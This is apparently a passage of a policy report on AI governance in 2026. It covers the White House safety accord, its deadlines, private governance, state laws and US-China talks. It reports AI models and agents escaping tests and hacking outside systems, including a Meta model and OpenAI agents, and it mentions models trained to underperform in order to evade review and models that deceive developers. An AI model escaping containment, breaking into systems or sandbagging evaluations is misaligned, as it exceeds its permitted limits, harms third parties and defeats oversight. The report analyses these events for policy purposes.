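Twenty-eight organisations, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump in September to release the framework. In their letter, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly and so avoid the review. It makes much less sense for the definitions, because without them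 companies outside the accord cannot tell which models a competitor should have submitted, and foreign governments cannot match the rule.

### Four layers of control

On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch and afterwards published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the accord is not specifically about AI that far exceeds people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

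Zuckerberg wrote the first draft, according to several people who spoke to Semafor and Politico. Stan (2026) writes in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The accord's one page of text describes four layers of control.

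| Layer | What the company promises | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Which results are bad enough to stop work |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can block a launch |
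| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have someone independent assess the controls | Who qualifies, what they may see and whether they may publish |
| Committee of independent directors | To oversee the other layers and make sure that problems get fixed | Whether the directors must tell the government anything |

This closely resembles how American companies check their accounts. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud, Congress required managers of listed companies to assess their companies' financial controls. Most large listed companies must also have an outside auditor check that assessment, and independent directors must oversee the auditor. But public bodies also enforce accounting standards and inspect the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has similar layers of oversight but no comparable standards or punishments.

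Recent events show how the layers could fail. On the day of the lunch, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team is little use if executives can ignore it, though a committee of directors might have made that harder. Outside testers make mistakes too. In an incident Meta disclosed in August, one of its models broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside testing firm, accidentally gave it internet access.

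The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. A president's signature does not exempt these meetings from competition law, so the accord does not give Amodei the waiver he asked for.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a company that breaks it faces no penalty under the accord itself. Ordinary law might still apply, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers. As with Anthropic's own pledges, though, a company runs that legal risk if it lies about a promise, but not if it openly drops one.

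Trump also told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That worry is reasonable, but it fits poorly with an agreement that relies on outside auditors. Trump did not seem fully content with self-policing either. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

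The accord's largest omission is any limit on how capable AI becomes or how fast it advances. A company could keep every promise and still develop more powerful AI as fast as it liked. Six competitors probably agreed so quickly because none had to give up an advantage to another. For the same reason, the accord does fairly well on compatible aims but does little about the race between companies.

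### Deadlines for December and January

The accord had no timetable at first. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Part of its job was to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). The task force soon told AI companies to report incidents, which the accord had not required, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

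On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. The White House now listed SpaceX, which owns xAI. The table follows *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Due by | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
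| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check that it is keeping the accord |

The dates make it easier to notice a broken promise, but nearly all of them are for setting things up. There is no date by which an auditor must finish an audit, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold the board review. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets. An auditor can then confirm that a company follows its own rules without judging whether those rules are any good.

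The commitments also require more of some companies than others. Anthropic already had outside evaluators by November, and the accord's wording allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor. A company without an outside evaluator or auditor had less than a month to find one.

### A start, or the job done

Amodei told reporters after the lunch that the accord was "a start", that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Sacks, who continued to advise Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu reads this as a claim that the job was done.

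The text allows both readings. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but nobody promised to do so. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, but he described it as something "the whole industry could come to", which need not involve a law. The vague wording let people with different plans sign the same accord, and they will have to settle their differences later.

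Events since then give Amodei's reading slightly more support. Within ten weeks the government had added deadlines and asked for incident reports, which it probably would not have done if the accord had been sufficient. But these additions are also voluntary, and Trump still opposes federal legislation. If the companies meet their deadlines, Sacks can cite that as proof that no law is needed. Missed deadlines would strengthen Amodei's argument for a law without adding votes to pass one.

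### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all but xAI had made these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting trained models from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

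A company that scored zero may still have had good security, because companies have good reason to keep their defences secret and the study could count only what they revealed. But rivals and governments can also see only what companies reveal, so a company that keeps its promise in secret does little to reassure them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. Four more joined later. In its framework, each company was supposed to define what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Twelve of the 20 companies had published one by the spring of 2025. xAI produced a draft on time but missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

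Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on risk or to say what would make them pause development. The criteria were stricter than the Seoul pledge, so a low score does not necessarily mean a broken promise. Still, the missing conditions for a pause were close to the main thing the companies had agreed to supply. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could reach 52% just by copying the best practices in the other frameworks, which suggests that the accord's regular meetings could help.

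Both studies describe an earlier period, and companies have since revised their policies. Still, the findings are discouraging for the accord. Companies tended to produce documents that outsiders could easily look for, but were vaguer about when they would stop. Most of what is due in December and January is again the kind of thing outsiders can easily look for.

### Offering the companies something in return

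Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, proposed a broader exchange in their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The AI Grand Bargain*. The government would help AI companies get electricity, recruit foreign talent and defend themselves against foreign spies. In return, the companies would help the government use AI for national security and work with it to manage the technology's dangers in keeping with democratic values.

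Unlike the accord, an exchange of this kind gives each side a reason to keep its word. The government could hold back a power connection from a company that refused an audit. But once a data centre has its electricity, the government has less to withhold, so it would need to provide the benefits in stages. Officials whose work depended on a company's models might also hesitate to punish it.

The bargain is a plan for winning, as its subtitle about "the innovation race" shows. It could make American policy more coherent at home, but it could also make a deal with China harder, because everything the companies receive would help them develop AI faster.

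### Private regulators with public licences

A different way to reward cooperation is to protect companies from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers caused harm by misusing their models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, and the government could withdraw the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

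Ball thinks that a single government regulator would do worse. The companies know far more than officials do, so regulators tend to defer to them. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups that AI threatens would also lobby the regulator to hold AI back. Congress may also underfund the agency, as Ball says it has done with the bureau that enforces chip export controls. A private body could pay more for experts and adopt new technology faster. It could also pass safety information between competitors who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

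Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certification costs a company $50 million a year and removes the risk of a $2 billion judgment. If the chance of such a judgment is 1% a year, the protection is worth $20 million and the company stays out. At 5% it is worth $100 million and the company joins. Private governance therefore attracts developers only if courts are strict, and it then shields those who join from some of their liability. Amodei, by contrast, wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with safety rules.

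Competition among the private bodies is another weakness. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies gave high marks to risky investments partly because the sellers paid them and could take their business elsewhere. Ball's answer is to threaten lenient auditors with the loss of their licence, which works only if officials can recognise them. The government would therefore still need some of the expertise that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

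Ball also argues that private governance can cross borders more easily than treaties. A developer in Paris or Seoul could sign a contract with an American auditor without waiting for a parliament to ratify it. Shipping offers some support for this: private classification societies inspect most of the world's merchant ships, insurers and governments rely on their certificates, and the main international association includes both Western societies and a Chinese one. But the association expelled its Russian member in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, so politics can still interfere. AI would also be harder than shipping, because an American law could not protect a company from lawsuits in a Chinese court, and Beijing would be unlikely to let a foreign auditor examine its best models. The approach could plausibly spread among allies, but it would probably not extend to China, where a treaty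 is most needed.

### What binding law adds

Several states have gone further than the federal government.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
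| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Sanders-Casar bill in Congress | Introduced in September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and its "precursors", a pause in advanced development, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The state laws make parts of the accord mandatory. Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the act covers, since it applies only to those with more than $500 million. It matters more that a company cannot withdraw from the laws when a rival pulls ahead.

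None of the three states limits how capable a model may be. The federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would, so it is the only measure in the table that would stop the race among American companies. It would not bind China, so alone it would be the one-sided pause that Trump and Amodei both reject. Its definition of a precursor is also contentious, and the libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that it would criminalise AI systems already in use. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

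Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws. If they succeeded without passing a federal standard, American companies would be left with little more than the accord. If the state laws survive, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit in 2028, even if they no longer feel morally bound by the accord.

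## The US-China talks of 2026 and the countries outside them

No American law can bind a Chinese developer, so a limit that covered both countries would have to come from the two governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. American officials say they also agreed to keep people in charge of major military decisions, but neither government has said that they agreed to slow AI development.

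### Washington: a dialogue and a channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they never held a second round. At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) think such talks are worth having because they give the United States some insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

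Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI as the seventh of the eight. The two sides set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

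The White House described the AI items in nearly the same words as Beijing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ mainly in that Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the American term, but the term appears nowhere in the Chinese list. Because the Trump administration uses it for all AI, a future promise about "super intelligence" could apply to every chatbot or to no existing system, depending on who reads it.

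Neither government said which incidents the channel is for. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The dialogue's next session was due that month, but there seems to be no public record that it took place.

### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

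On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told an audience in New York that he wanted the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

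Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said, without defining the term, that they had also discussed superintelligence with great interest. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports only that the two men wanted to cooperate on safety rules.

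The next day Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Governments choose what to put in these summaries, so the omission does not mean that Bessent was wrong, but it lets Xi later deny making the promise.

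| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Agreed, next session "by" November | Agreed, next session "in" November | Who attends and whether they publish anything |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Which incidents, who answers, what follows |
| Military crisis communication | Agreed to speed up work | Memorandum "as soon as possible" | Date and contents |
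| Minimum guardrails | Agreed | Not mentioned | What they are |
| People in military decisions | Agreed | Not mentioned | Which decisions, what role for people, how to check |

On the day he described the guardrails, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Opposes ‘Globalist Regulation’ of AI at APEC Summit in China* (2026) notes that a Turkish news agency's headline used "globalist" instead of "robust". "Globalist" would limit his objection to rules made by international bodies, while "robust" would extend it to strong rules of any origin, including American ones.

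Either version is compatible with what Bessent described. A rule about military decisions restrains generals, who already take orders from the president, and barely affects AI companies. Trump has consistently refused to restrain the companies with a limit on training.

### When a government would send a warning

The incident channel has the clearest backing from both sides, but its use will depend on the type of incident. Suppose a group of American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in the summer, and broke into a Chinese bank. Washington would want to warn Beijing quickly, because Beijing might otherwise mistake the break-in for an attack. Such a warning needs little goodwill, since the sender benefits as much as the recipient.

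A claim that an attack was an accident needs some evidence, because a real attacker would say the same. Washington would have to hand over something Beijing could use, such as the agents' methods or a way to shut them down. One model is the international convention on nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl. If the radiation could matter to another state, the convention requires a country to report when and where the accident happened, what kind it was and what has escaped. The United States and China both belong to it.

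Countries are harder to persuade to report accidents that stay inside their borders. Other developers could learn from these accidents, but reporting one is embarrassing and reveals what the country's models can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has one such accident a year, and that reporting it loses that country 1 point and gains the other 3. If both always report, each gains a net 2 points a year. A country that hides its own accidents while still receiving reports gains 3 points a year, until the other finds out and stops reporting too.

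If every hidden accident comes to light within the year, a government does better to report an accident than hide it as long as the arrangement has at least a one-in-three chance of lasting another year. If only half come to light, the chance has to be at least one in two. If one in ten does, it has to be at least 83%, which is a lot to expect of relations between Washington and Beijing. The channel will therefore probably carry few warnings except about accidents the other side would notice anyway.

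Companies usually learn of an accident before governments do. New York's law will give them 72 hours to report one, and AI agents that spread through computer networks could do most of their damage in that time, before Washington had any information to pass on.

A call also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The military memorandum might help if it obliged both sides to answer calls, but its text does not yet exist.

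### What "human involvement" would require

Bessent gave two different rules in one sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The broad rule is that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrow one is that AI may not act on its own in "major military actions". The broad rule would cover a ship's missile defences, which sometimes have to fire before a sailor has time to think. The narrow rule might cover only something as large as starting a war. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

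Both countries could probably accept either version without changing many weapons. American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China defined the weapons that concerned it by five features that hardly anyone would want to combine in one weapon: being lethal, running without any human intervention, being impossible to stop, killing indiscriminately and learning in ways that might exceed what people expected.

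Checking would be very difficult, because a drone that needs an officer's permission to fire looks the same as one that does not, and a software update could remove the requirement. The officer's approval can also become a formality, for example if they have to approve 600 targets in a ten-hour shift, which leaves one minute for each.

The agreement still has some value, because neither government wants its own software to start a war, and each has reason to keep people in charge of the gravest decisions whatever the other does. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this at the time. The Shenzhen agreement would be an advance on the 2024 one if Beijing confirmed it and it covered more than nuclear weapons.

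### What Beijing says it wants

Xi was calling for human control of AI before the alarms of 2026. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023, said that AI should always remain under human control. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's leading committee, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. That September, Chinese regulators supported a framework that listed loss of control among the dangers. This consistency suggests that the concern is more than a diplomatic courtesy, but it also makes his words in Shenzhen weak evidence of any new willingness to accept limits.

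In the same documents, China insists on its right to develop. The 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and Beijing sees American chip controls as an example of this obstruction. IANS reports that at the APEC summit Xi called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and offered $20 million for cooperation among APEC members.

Chinese leaders and state-backed media at first dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering meant to give America an advantage. Trump had said that the slowdown it proposed would help China. Beijing soon became more open to talks, and by 28 September it was describing dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" on AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

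In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, carried an article on an intelligence explosion, another name for runaway recursive self-improvement. *Qiushi* publishes Xi's speeches alongside essays by officials and scholars. An essay there is not a decision by the leadership, but the editors do not print what the Party considers unfit for discussion. Mazarr found that most Chinese experts expected no sudden decisive moment in AI, but the article shows that the Party now takes the possibility seriously enough to debate it.

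That could lead Chinese officials to seek limits on everyone if they fear that people will lose control of AI. But if their fear is that America will develop transformative AI first, they may speed up or prepare the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted.

China's proposals for international institutions mostly concern access to AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use the technology. Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. Such a body could spread safety standards, and it would give China influence over them. The original proposal would not cap computing power or model capabilities.

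### How far Chinese companies and the state agree

Some Chinese developers speak of self-improving AI much as American ones do. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented superintelligence as the goal and described a path to it in which AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, sounded more worried that November, when he said that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that companies should warn society about it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments, including promises to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

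Chinese companies and officials both want a strong national AI industry, but the state's published priorities are more practical. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new AI devices and agents to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A factory can benefit from such a programme without using the world's best model.

Chips are the clearest case. A company rushing to build superintelligence would buy the best chips it could get. Beijing has discouraged some of those purchases because it wants independence from American suppliers. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few Nvidia H200s while the country built its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, China is giving up some progress now for security later.

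Publishing models openly may become another point of conflict. A company that cannot match its American rivals' data centres can win foreign users this way, but the commerce ministry's draft export rules would require a licence for some releases. Beijing also reviews public chatbots before launch, mostly for political content. Officials can use the review to hold back a product, but it was not designed to test whether a model can do AI research.

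These powers matter for a deal with Washington. In Putnam's terms, Beijing is less likely than Washington to sign in good faith and then fail to deliver, because no Chinese company can lobby a legislature to block the agreement. But independent journalists, courts and whistleblowers also have little room in China to expose cheating, so outsiders would find it harder to check Beijing's compliance than Washington's.

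### Britain, the European Union, the G20 and the United Nations

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed an agreement between countries that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the proposal under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

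Much of this overlaps with what Washington and Beijing already say. Xi talks about human control, and the White House accord calls for outside auditors. Britain also has a government institute that tests frontier models, so it could contribute expertise as well as a text. But the G20 works by consensus, has no permanent secretariat and cannot enforce its decisions. The same is true of its AI Prosperity Compact, whatever individual members promise under it. When the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, the other members adopted a declaration, and American policy did not change.

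Burnham's position also has a weakness at home. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a law in September. It is harder for him to persuade others to accept independent checks that British companies do not yet face.

The European Union has legal power over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

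This power covers only part of the problem. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses and, to some extent, research on models before anyone sells them. A developer could keep its most capable model in-house and use it to build the next one without offering it in Europe. The Commission can order a Chinese company to withdraw an open model from the market, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. If it restricted an American model while people were still using those copies, Washington would say Europe was helping China. Trump has already threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

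The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue among governments. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. In September 2025, an American official told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Security Council could impose binding rules, but either the United States or China could veto them.

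None of these institutions can bind Trump and Xi. They could make a bargain harder to reach if every member had to approve its terms, because each would add its own demands. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided this problem because American, British and Soviet delegates wrote it by themselves, in less than two weeks in Moscow, after years of wider negotiations had produced no agreement. More than a hundred countries then signed it. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

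Other countries would matter more after a US-China bargain than before one. A limit would have to extend to developers elsewhere, and Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan could help enforce it through their hold on the chip supply. Both sides might also find it easier to admit inspectors from a country outside the rivalry. The Manchester Compact could be useful preparation for these roles if it specified what an incident report or an independent check should contain and left the limits to Washington and Beijing.

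### Agreement without trust

People who favour limited rules argue that the two governments do not need to trust each other. A rule can last if each side would keep it anyway, or can see when the other breaks it. In 1972 the US and Soviet navies agreed to keep their ships clear of each other and to stop practising attacks by aiming guns at one another. A captain could see a breach from the bridge, and officers met every year to review complaints. The navies stayed enemies, but dangerous encounters became less common.

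The test ban worked for a similar reason. It prohibited explosions in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections. But both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground, so a rule that covers only easily detected activities may shift the race to ones that nobody can detect.

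Rules about runaway AI agents and open releases look feasible without inspectors, because other governments would usually notice a breach. Limiting recursive self-improvement does not look feasible without inspectors.

Sceptics expect no enforceable agreement even on the easier subjects. No court or inspectorate can enforce anything agreed in 2026, and the goodwill depends heavily on Trump and Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicts that new American chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington will test that goodwill. A trade truce runs out in January 2027, and the two leaders were due to discuss its future at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If AI safety becomes something to trade against tariffs, either side could suspend the incident channel in protest over an unrelated dispute.

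This criticism is strong against the guardrails and the military promise, which have no agreed text, but weaker against the channel and the exchange of testing methods, because both sides gain from them directly and nobody has to enforce them. But officials will probably share only general testing practices and keep their best tests to themselves, because a method for testing whether a model can hack a power grid also helps someone who wants to use a model that way.

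A third group thinks that safety measures are possible but a slowdown is not. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". Some arithmetic supports this. If testing and security used 2% of a developer's research capacity, the developer would lose about a week of progress a year. A six-month lead over a rival that took no such measures would then last about 25 years, while a one-year pause would put the developer six months behind.

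Bessent holds a similar position. He wants shared warnings and human control, but also wants American laboratories to keep their lead. In 2026, the two governments acted more in line with this position than with either of the others. They agreed on measures that required little sacrifice and did not limit the speed of AI development.

But safety rules are easy to accept only while the models pass the safety tests. If a test shows that a new model deceives its developers or tries to escape, the developer has to fix it, which could take a week or a year. A government that promised to take the result seriously would then have to accept a delay while its rival carried on. Trump and Xi have not said what they would do in that case.
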